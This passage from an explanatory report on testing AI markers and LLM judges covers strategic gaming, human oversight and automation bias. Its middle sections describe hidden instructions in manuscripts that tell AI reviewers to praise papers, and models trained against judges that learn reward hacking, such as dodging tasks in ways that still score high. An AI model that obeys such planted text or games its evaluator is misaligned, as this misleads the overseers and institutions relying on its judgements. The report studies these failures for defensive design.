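Later evidence is mixed. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which LLM-based scorers favoured text written by GPT models. But in the Durham physics essays, Yeadon and colleagues found that AI markers usually gave AI-written work lower marks than student work, while human markers gave the two almost identical averages (66.4 and 66.2). An exam board therefore can't correct for this bias by applying a standard deduction or bonus to suspected AI essays. If candidates can use AI, as in most coursework, the board has to include AI-written and AI-edited essays in its tests and measure its own evaluator's error on them.

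### Holding out whole categories

A developer who splits marked answers at random into a training set and a test set will have answers to the same questions in both. The test then measures how well the evaluator marks new answers to old questions. To find out how the evaluator handles new questions, the developer has to choose some questions and keep all their answers out of development. With ten questions, the developer can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until all ten have been tested.

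The same method works for other categories. A board can hold out a training college or an exam centre, a sensible precaution because hospital models have also failed at new sites. It can also develop the evaluator on scripts up to 2025 and test it on scripts from 2026. For an LLM judge of other AI systems, the category to hold out is the model that wrote the answers.

Developers of LLM judges need to do this testing even if they have not trained the model on marked scripts, because they still choose a prompt. Corsi and colleagues found that a prompt's ranking at one university did little to predict its ranking at another, with correlations ranging from −0.61 to 0.53 and a median of about zero. Some of this is noise, as only 27 of the essays used to compare the prompts came from Cambridge. Even so, a board should choose its prompt on some questions and measure accuracy on others.

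The number of categories limits what these tests can establish, however many scripts each category contains. Thousands of essays from three universities show how the evaluator performs at only those three. If an evaluator marks all ten randomly chosen held-out questions well, the board can be 95% confident only that it would mark fewer than about 26% of such questions badly, because an evaluator that marked 26% badly would have about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of marking all ten well. The board should look at the worst result as well as the average, because the next paper may contain a question like the one that produced it.

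### Stress sets and limits on use

Some important cases are too rare to appear in a held-out sample. A stress set is a collection of difficult cases that the board assembles. For the licensing exam, it might include correct answers in note form, correct answers by an unusual method, fluent answers with one dangerous error, and pairs of answers that differ only in phrasing. The results show where the system is weak, but they don't give an error rate for the exam because the board chose the cases for their difficulty.

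*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides a stress set of 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. Answers that are hard for one judge seem to be hard for the others too. When three judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was far less accurate than usual, and one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%.

The researchers also offer an easier set of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these is 70%, up from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a caption. Some of the gain is automatic, because the researchers chose the requests by the judges' accuracy and then reported accuracy on the same data. Dropping difficult requests also leaves some harms untested.

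The board can use the test results to limit what the evaluator may mark. It might let the evaluator mark short factual answers in English on subjects the tests covered, and have examiners mark essays, answers to questions in new formats, and answers affected by a recent change in professional rules. It should apply these limits before marking starts, since each depends on something the board already knows. A change to the evaluator would require new tests.

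### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A board can't foresee every unusual script, so an evaluator also needs a way to abstain and pass a case to a person. Testing companies have done this for years. E-rater withholds a score when it flags a response as unscorable, and Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor sends answers to human raters when its confidence is low (Burleigh, 2026, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*).

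The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. Burleigh tested this on 2,100 marking decisions about school mathematics that three experts had each made as well. The chance that a correct decision had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one (the AUROC) was 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.678 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini used only three different confidence values across all the decisions. All three models tended to give lower confidence where the experts disagreed.

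The difference between these figures matters a great deal in practice. Suppose examiners read the 2,000 scripts in the example exam on which the evaluator is least confident, and correct every error they find. By a rough calculation, they would correct about 900 of the 1,400 errors if the AUROC were 0.857 and about 530 if it were 0.678. They would correct 280 by picking scripts at random. (This assumes that the confidence scores for right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width.)

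A model's stated confidence doesn't always indicate whether its marks are accurate. Corsi and colleagues found it uninformative on university essays and left it out of their analysis. Agreement between the three models was no better a guide, since they agreed most closely at Manchester Metropolitan, where their marks were furthest from the examiners'.

A model can also flag the parts of an answer that need rechecking. In *What a difference two years make* (2026), Kortemeyer had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich and flag problems such as illegible writing or conflicting answers. The model left 63% of the marking decisions unflagged. The teaching assistants' marks accounted for 93.7% of the variation in the model's totals for complete exams (R² = 0.937) and 98.0% for the unflagged parts (R² = 0.980).

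The flags probably helped, but the rise in R² may exaggerate how much. Kortemeyer added up the parts that remained for each student, so a student with few remaining parts had a low total from both the model and the assistants. This increases R² even if the flags are useless. Dropping the same number of parts at random would show how much of the improvement came from the flags. Having people make 37% of the decisions would also be a lot of work for a large exam.

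Marking the same work repeatedly is a weaker check. A system from 2024 marked each exam ten times. Excluding the exams with the most variable marks, and a few with very low totals, raised R² only from 0.46 to 0.49. If the system misread a student's handwriting at the start, it could give the same wrong mark every time.

Some newer methods offer a guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled cases to set a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen level. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web for evidence, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the case to a person. The guarantee assumes that the labelled and live cases come from the same distribution, so it no longer applies when that distribution shifts.

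Suppose an evaluator with such a threshold is wrong in 2% of its verdicts on candidates who trained locally and 14% of its verdicts on candidates who trained abroad. If a quarter of the verdicts are on candidates who trained abroad, the overall error rate is 5%. If that share grows to half, the rate rises to 8%, although the evaluator and the threshold have not changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites findings that confidence scores become less accurate when cases differ from those used in validation, and that such guarantees fail unless someone verifies them again on the new cases.

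Other methods return a set of possible verdicts that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. An evaluator could meet that standard by returning both "pass" and "fail" for every candidate, which would not help anyone tell good candidates from bad ones. *CS-WCP* (2026), which adapts this approach to changing traffic, cautions that meeting the standard does not establish that a judge is accurate or unbiased, and recommends treating a large set as an abstention.

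An out-of-range detector measures how much a script differs from those used in validation, for example in vocabulary or length, and refers any script beyond a set limit to a person. This could catch an answer in another language or one that uses an unfamiliar method. It would miss concept shift if the scripts looked the same as last year's. It could also refer many scripts unnecessarily. In Gayed's test, every essay answered a question that was new to the model, yet accuracy held steady. Published results for such detectors on exam scripts are hard to find, so a board would need to run its own test. It could hold out a question, let the detector choose which answers to refer, and have examiners blind-mark a random sample of both the referred answers and the rest. If the model's errors are no more common among the referred answers than among the rest, the detector isn't helping.

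## Testing against people and systems that seek a high score

A candidate who knows what the evaluator rewards may be able to write a script that scores far better than it deserves but looks ordinary, so an out-of-range detector won't refer it. Holding out categories of old scripts doesn't prepare the board for this, because most of the people who wrote them were writing for human examiners. The board has to test the evaluator against people who try to get a high score by any means available.

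Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give an example of this problem in *Strategic Classification*. Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a college could use the number of books at home to help predict who will succeed. If the college announces this, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The number of books predicted success because it was correlated with other things, such as reading, that buying books in bulk doesn't change. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Validation on old data can't rule this out, because the data came from people who had no reason to buy books to help their children get in.

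### A game with a published rule

Hardt and colleagues treat the situation as a game in which the assessor moves first. The assessor publishes a rule *f* that gives each person +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with features *x* then chooses new features *y* to make

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

as large as possible, where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing from *x* to *y*. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person who would be rejected changes only if it costs less than 2. The assessor's payoff is the share of people who get the verdict that their original features deserved. It should therefore choose the rule that will be most accurate after everyone has responded, which may not be the rule that best fits the old data.

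Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, passing is worth £2,000 to each candidate, and coaching in exam tricks adds one mark for every £200 without teaching anything. Everyone who would honestly score between 51 and 59 buys enough coaching to reach 60, because even nine marks cost only £1,800. The board can respond by raising the pass mark to 69. Someone who would honestly score 59 now needs ten marks, which cost the full £2,000, so coaching is worth buying only for candidates who deserve to pass. Every result is correct again, but candidates who would honestly score 60 to 68 have to pay for useless coaching to get a pass they already deserved.

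Some candidates can't afford enough coaching to pass. If coaching costs one group £400 a mark, perhaps because its members live far from a coaching centre, they will buy at most four marks. Those who would score 60 to 64 without coaching therefore fail, even though they deserve to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) concludes more generally that making a rule more robust to gaming also widens the gap between what disadvantaged and advantaged groups have to spend to satisfy it.

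The game relies on strong assumptions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) notes that work in this field typically assumes that everyone has the same costs and that the assessor knows them. Hardt and colleagues' efficient methods also need costs of a special form, under which moving between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this unrealistic, because different students are good at different things. Hardt and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, even finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

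A board can still use the basic idea without solving the game. It can list what its evaluator seems to reward and estimate how hard each item would be for a weak candidate to fake. A candidate can pad an essay in minutes, but the easiest way to get a dose calculation right is usually to learn how to do it.

### Improvement or gaming

In the original game, every change counts as gaming, because the verdict is compared with what each person deserved at the start. That is wrong for a candidate who reads the published criteria, sees that the exam covers drug interactions and studies them. Later work, which *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* calls research on "strategic improvements", allows for changes that make people better qualified. An exam board wants those changes, which are one of the main reasons to publish criteria.

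To distinguish real learning from tricks that raise the evaluator's score, the board can check whether the reference judgement rises with that score. Suppose coaching raises a candidate's machine mark by eight points. If blind examiners' marks rise by seven, the coaching has mostly taught real skill, but if they rise by only one, it has mostly taught the candidate how the machine marks. Polish can mislead examiners too, so a different kind of task, such as an oral exam, gives stronger evidence.

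The distinction is hardest to draw when only the presentation changes. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) built a system that revised research papers in response to reviews by AI models. It could rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion, but could not change the experiments, figures or results. After at most eight rounds, the papers' scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least a point. Stressing a paper's strengths reliably raised its score, but trying to explain away its weaknesses often backfired.

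Some of that rise may be deserved, since a clearer paper is more useful to its readers. Blind human reviews of both versions would show how much. The AI reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, so the size of the effect on current models is unknown. Anyone who repeats the test should also have the final version reviewed again, because keeping the best-scoring draft tends to favor drafts that scored well by luck.

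### Essays, manuscripts and résumés

The best-known case in essay marking is from 2014, when Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students on a program that produced long, grammatical, meaningless essays full of rare words. Commercial scoring engines gave the essays high marks because engines of that generation measured features that usually accompany good writing, which these essays had. A modern language model would identify most such essays as nonsense, but it processes the candidate's text in the same way as its own instructions, so it may follow instructions that a candidate puts in the essay.

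In July 2025, Lin found 18 manuscripts on a public preprint site with hidden text telling AI reviewers to praise them (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2025). Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could have hidden such text in the copy they sent to a conference and removed it before posting the paper publicly. Some defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin is unconvinced, since a trap needs only a harmless marker, whereas these instructions all asked for favourable reviews.

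The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) responded that month. Its *Publication Ethics* calls hidden text meant to get a good review scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to use language models. It compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. ICML found a handful of cases among papers it had already accepted, but let those papers stand because the conference was about a week away.

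ICML's rules for 2026 are harsher. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject all of an author's submissions over one hidden instruction, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) reports that one author, whose paper a conference had rejected over a hidden instruction, admitted to adding it without consulting the co-authors.

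ICML used the same technique to check its reviewers. It hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any language model to include two phrases in its review, which the organisers had picked at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but had used them to help write 795 reviews. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers. The organisers say that the method catches only the most careless reviewers, so the true number of violators was probably higher.

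Authors have good reason to write for AI reviewers. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites an analysis that flagged about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, as entirely AI-generated. In the paper's own tests on papers with long appendices, recent GPT and Claude models drew 62% of their criticisms at least partly from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers in 2020–2023. An author who knew this might get a better review by leaving supporting evidence out.

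In hiring, applicants can gain an advantage without meaning to if they write their résumés with the same language model the employer uses for screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common and had several language models write their own versions. The models then compared résumés as an employer's screening system might. Most of the models strongly preferred their own versions to the human ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

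This may be partly a preference for AI writing in general, because GPT-4o, which had one of the strongest preferences for its own résumés over human ones, did not consistently prefer them to résumés by other models. If so, most of the benefit comes from using any good model, and applicants who use none are at a disadvantage. Telling the screening model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the preference by 17% to 63%. The models in the study are old, so an employer should run the same comparison on the model it uses now.

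Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM, who catalogued 12 biases in LLM judges, advise against using the same model to write and to judge. An AI developer can follow that advice, but an employer can't because it doesn't control which model its applicants use.

### Many attempts

People can exploit an evaluator's errors without understanding them if they try often enough. If a bad answer has a 2% chance of passing and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. The example exam's evaluator passes 10% of unqualified candidates, so they would need far fewer attempts to have the same chance.

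| Attempts | 2% chance of a false pass | 10% chance of a false pass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an engine always gives the same script the same mark, a script that fails once will fail all 50 times it is submitted. But a candidate who changes something each time and sees the new score can do better than the table shows, because each score helps them decide what to change next.

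AI developers often do this deliberately. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and an evaluator picks the one it scores highest. The method works well when good answers are fairly common but badly when they are rare. For example, on a problem where only one answer in 1,000 is right, an evaluator that passes every right answer and 2% of wrong ones will pass 100 right answers and 1,998 wrong ones out of 100,000. Fewer than 5% of the answers that pass are correct, even though the evaluator judges 98% of all answers correctly.

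### Training a model against an evaluator

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, an evaluator scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, the model will have learned to produce whatever raises the score, including answers that score well only because of the evaluator's mistakes. This can happen even if the model has no notion of cheating.

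Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. They studied reward models, which are evaluators trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model's score as the "true" score and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they optimised answers against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

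For best-of-*n* sampling, the true score followed the curve

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence, which here equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.) The constant α is the rate of improvement at the start, and β determines how quickly the evaluator's errors undo it. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, it peaks when the evaluator picks from about 150 answers, and picking from more makes the result worse. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with a different formula but a similar rise and fall.

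Random noise in the scores explains only part of this. If a quarter of the variation in scores is noise and the rest is quality, an answer that scores ten points above average is on average only 7.5 points better. But under simple assumptions about the noise, a higher score still means a better answer. The true score falls only if the highest-scoring answers get their scores from something that displaces quality. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the problem but did not remove it.

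Those experiments used GPT-3 models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in a training method with no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed that it also happens when an LLM judge applies a written rubric. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. During training, they regularly had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the model's answers to other medical questions. The training judge's score on those questions climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A difference in strictness would explain a constant gap between the two judges' scores, but not why the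 scores moved in opposite directions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of reward hacking. The first is a judge that misapplies its rubric. Among the criteria that a weak judge marked as newly satisfied, they measured the share that three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With a stronger judge in training, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

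The second cause is an incomplete rubric. Even when the model had been trained with the stronger judge, panel members who saw the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of medical questions, while the same panel members without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Many exam mark schemes have a similar imbalance, which rewards candidates who write down everything they can remember.

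A better judge can also fail in a way that is harder to notice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against judges that reason before giving a score. The strong model used as the standard of quality rated the results very highly. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to avoid the task in a stock way that earned high scores from the judges. The same tactic worked on GPT-4.1, the judge of a public benchmark, where one small model beat several much stronger ones at creative writing. A graph of the strong model's scores would have shown steady progress even though the small models were avoiding the task.

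Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that an evaluator's error rate matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger the errors. In one study, researchers reversed the evaluator's verdicts on a random 40% of mathematics questions, and the trained model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% without the errors. In another, training with an evaluator that wrongly passed any answer containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 86% to below 1%. Random errors mostly slow learning down because they cancel out over many answers, but a model that learns to trigger an error is rewarded every time it does so.

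Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied which of a judge's errors a model finds first. In eight training runs, they gave judges a known bias, such as a preference for certain words or for self-praise. The model began to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 steps in six runs and never did in the other two. It found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. The features that best predict quality in old data may therefore be among the first to stop predicting it during training.

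Systems trained with a rubric don't always game it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two other judges, which saw reference answers but not the rubric, also rated systems trained with the rubric above systems trained without it. However, both judges were models, and the gains were only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

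### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit attempts. In the example exam, if errors are independent and nobody learns anything between sittings, a second attempt passes 1,020 of the 1,200 qualified candidates who wrongly failed and 180 of the 1,800 unqualified candidates who rightly failed. A third attempt passes 153 more qualified candidates and 162 more unqualified ones, so the board has a good case for allowing two machine-marked attempts and having examiners mark the third. But if the evaluator is a public language model with a published rubric, a limit doesn't stop candidates from practising on something very like it as often as they want.

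To guard against hidden instructions, the board can put the candidate's script in a separate, marked field and tell the model to treat everything in it as material to be judged. Models sometimes follow instructions in the script anyway, so it is safer to first remove any text a human reader wouldn't see. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a document with the text that software can read from an image of the page. The board should then test the whole system with harmless instructions of its own. These steps don't help against visible persuasion, such as a confident opening paragraph, and hidden text isn't proof of guilt. Another conference, NeurIPS, hid instructions in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers using AI. One reviewer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had put them there, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts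 to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

Rotating the criteria makes any one trick less dependable. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric at each training step. Late in training, the stronger judge gave answers to science questions an average score of 57% with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50% with the full rubric. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, so rotation slowed the decline without preventing it. An exam board could similarly draw part of the mark scheme at random after the exam, but it would have to use the same criteria for every candidate. Even then, candidates could fairly complain if the draw left out what they did best, and a shorter mark scheme measures competence less precisely.

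Using several evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two evaluators each pass 2% of bad answers, and an answer must satisfy both. If their errors are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 2% chance of getting a bad answer through, compared with 64% against one evaluator. If the second evaluator repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance is 39%. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. By a standard formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44 between their errors. At that correlation, even 100 judges would provide only about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The mistakes of an examiner, a language model and a simple rule probably differ more than those of three language models.

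Requiring two evaluators to agree also fails more qualified candidates. The example exam's evaluator passes 85% of them. If a second, independent evaluator had the same pass rate, both would pass only 72%, and wrongful fails would rise from 1,200 to 2,220. Sending disagreements to an examiner would be better. For AI developers, the drawback is expense, since the stronger judge in the *Rubric Dropout* study cost 20 times as much as the training judge. They can use such a judge for occasional checks, but if they repeatedly choose the version of a model that it scores highest, they are optimising against that judge too.

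Unannounced human marking is the hardest check to game, because candidates can't know which scripts examiners will read. It detects common tricks much better than the individuals who use them. If 400 unqualified candidates pass by padding their essays, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 400 scripts will include about 16 of them, and the number of wrongful passes in the sample will rise from about 8 to about 24. Any one of those candidates has only a 4% chance of being in the sample, so the check is a weak deterrent, and it will probably miss a trick that only three people know.

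The board can look for such tricks before the exam by paying people to find them. It might give experienced coaches 200 failing scripts and ask them to raise the evaluator's marks by any means a candidate could use. If the evaluator then passes 70 of the revised scripts and examiners marking blind pass only 30 of those, the coaches have gamed the evaluator on 40 scripts, or 20% of the total. The board should repeat the trial with testers who know only the published criteria and with testers who can query the evaluator, because the difference shows how much a leak would help candidates game it. The board can also train a small language model to get high marks from a copy of the evaluator and have people read what the model writes. Liu and colleagues' work suggests that even a small model can find weaknesses in a much stronger judge. These trials are expensive, and one that finds nothing shows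 only that those testers failed with the time and access they had.

### What candidates have a right to know

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy, which the board might consider for its evaluator after any of these trials, is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. They accept that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret. Secrecy also puts candidates who study alone at a disadvantage, because a coaching firm with hundreds of clients can compare their scripts and marks and infer what the evaluator rewards.

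Candidates have a strong claim to know the criteria, because they need them to prepare properly and to tell whether a result is worth challenging. Publishing the criteria also encourages real improvement. Candidates have a much weaker claim to know which scripts examiners will re-mark or how the board screens for hidden text, because that information wouldn't help them learn the subject. The board can say that it makes these checks and keep the details private. NeurIPS did roughly this when it declined to discuss its hidden instructions in detail. ICML still caught hundreds of people with a method that was public for almost the whole review period, so a check doesn't always need secrecy to work, at least against careless people.

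Disclosure is difficult when the evaluator rewards a feature that the criteria don't mention, such as length. Telling candidates would encourage them to pad their answers, but not telling them would mean judging them by a standard they don't know about. Neither is acceptable in a licensing exam, so the board should remove the feature's influence or have examiners mark the questions it affects.

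## Designing human review that catches errors

Examiners who mark a question themselves don't depend on the evaluator, but marking everything by hand gives up the savings the board adopted it for. Most institutions therefore have a person check the machine's verdict. Reviewers miss some errors, although several earlier calculations were based on the assumption that examiners correct every error they read. How many they miss can depend on whether they see the machine's verdict before forming their own.

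The verdict can affect a reviewer in two ways. Anchoring pulls a judgement towards a number the reviewer has just seen, so an examiner who would have given an essay 62 may give it 55 after seeing a machine's 50. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system without checking its output against other evidence. It leads some people to act on wrong advice, and others to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. In the example exam, an examiner might confirm a wrongful fail, or never open an unqualified candidate's script because the evaluator passed it.

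A human signature on a result doesn't show that anyone judged the case. An examiner who signs all 10,000 verdicts without reading the scripts will be right on 86% of them, because the evaluator is right that often. This examiner's record will look much like that of a careful one who read every script and usually agreed, and only the scripts that the evaluator got wrong can distinguish the two.

### When people see the machine's answer first

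Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, along with a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with only one right answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

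When the 5 was three marks too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 marks away from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. About half of the error remained, although finding the right mark took no expertise. Goulas and colleagues estimate, using a regression, that the AI label increased the teachers' error by 22%, while the raw averages differ by 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The example exam's evaluator mostly errs towards harshness, the direction in which these teachers deferred more to AI. Every teacher saw a mark before giving their own, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without one.

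Wrong suggestions can have much larger effects on harder material. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

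Two pathology experiments found less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Switching corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times, or in about 7% of assessments. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports harm from adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the harm followed about 10% of its errors. A board should use the share of AI errors that lead to harm, because a reviewer can look safe simply by working with a system that is rarely wrong.

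Reviewers with no bias of their own can also pass on bias from an AI system. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied 528 people in the United States who chose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. The participant therefore had to favour one group or choose the unsuitable candidate, in which case the researchers discarded the trial. The analysis covered 1,526 scenarios. The results for high-status jobs were as follows.

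| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People resisted slightly when the AI's bias was total, but otherwise reproduced it almost exactly. The recommendations swayed even some people who called them poor. The study shows that reading one shortlist at a time is a poor way to detect bias, since each choice looks reasonable on its own. However, the participants were not professional recruiters and the candidates were equally good, so we can't conclude that people would choose a clearly worse candidate 90% of the time.

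Wilson and colleagues also gave some participants a test of unconscious associations about race and status before they chose candidates. The test seemed to increase selection of candidates who contradicted the stereotype by about 13%, but no single comparison was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on the test.

### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this research, covering 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). For choices from a fixed set of options, which would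 include passing or failing a candidate, the loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27).

The effect depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, combining them with the AI improved performance by 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Both results appeared in one set of experiments, where the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination scored 69%, which was still below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

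The results behind these averages varied greatly between experiments, and the AI systems tested are now old. As AI evaluators improve, human reviewers' changes will do more harm than good overall in more institutions, as in the hotel-review case. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, so neither is a dependable remedy.

People can also give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of what they already knew, even though the two overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these errors, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI,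 and seldom to a person assisted by AI. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, proposes letting the AI read the cases on which it is confident. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many laws nevertheless treat a person's involvement as protection in itself. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, as Ofqual's rule on marking does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

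Green argues that none of these reliably protects people. An institution can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion doesn't help if people use it badly. London police officers judged face-recognition matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. The rules on meaningful oversight don't define it, and the usual suggestions, such as explaining the algorithm, have done poorly in experiments. The task is also contradictory, because an institution typically buys a system that outperforms its staff and then asks the same staff to find the system's mistakes.

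If a rule allows a flawed system as long as somebody checks it, the institution has less reason to fix the system and can blame the checker when the system fails. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

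Green would keep people involved in decisions. He proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it must justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He also accepts that better designs might help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes up that possibility and draws on several disciplines to examine what effective oversight requires. Green himself cites some encouraging evidence from a study in which child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

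The experiments support Green most clearly where people approve or reject a verdict they are shown. They are much weaker evidence against asking an examiner to mark a script from scratch. Green observes that judging a machine's prediction is harder than making one's own, which is a good reason to let examiners mark scripts themselves. His point about responsibility applies to any design, so a board should be responsible for the evaluator's errors however many examiners read the scripts.

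### Comparing the designs on the example exam

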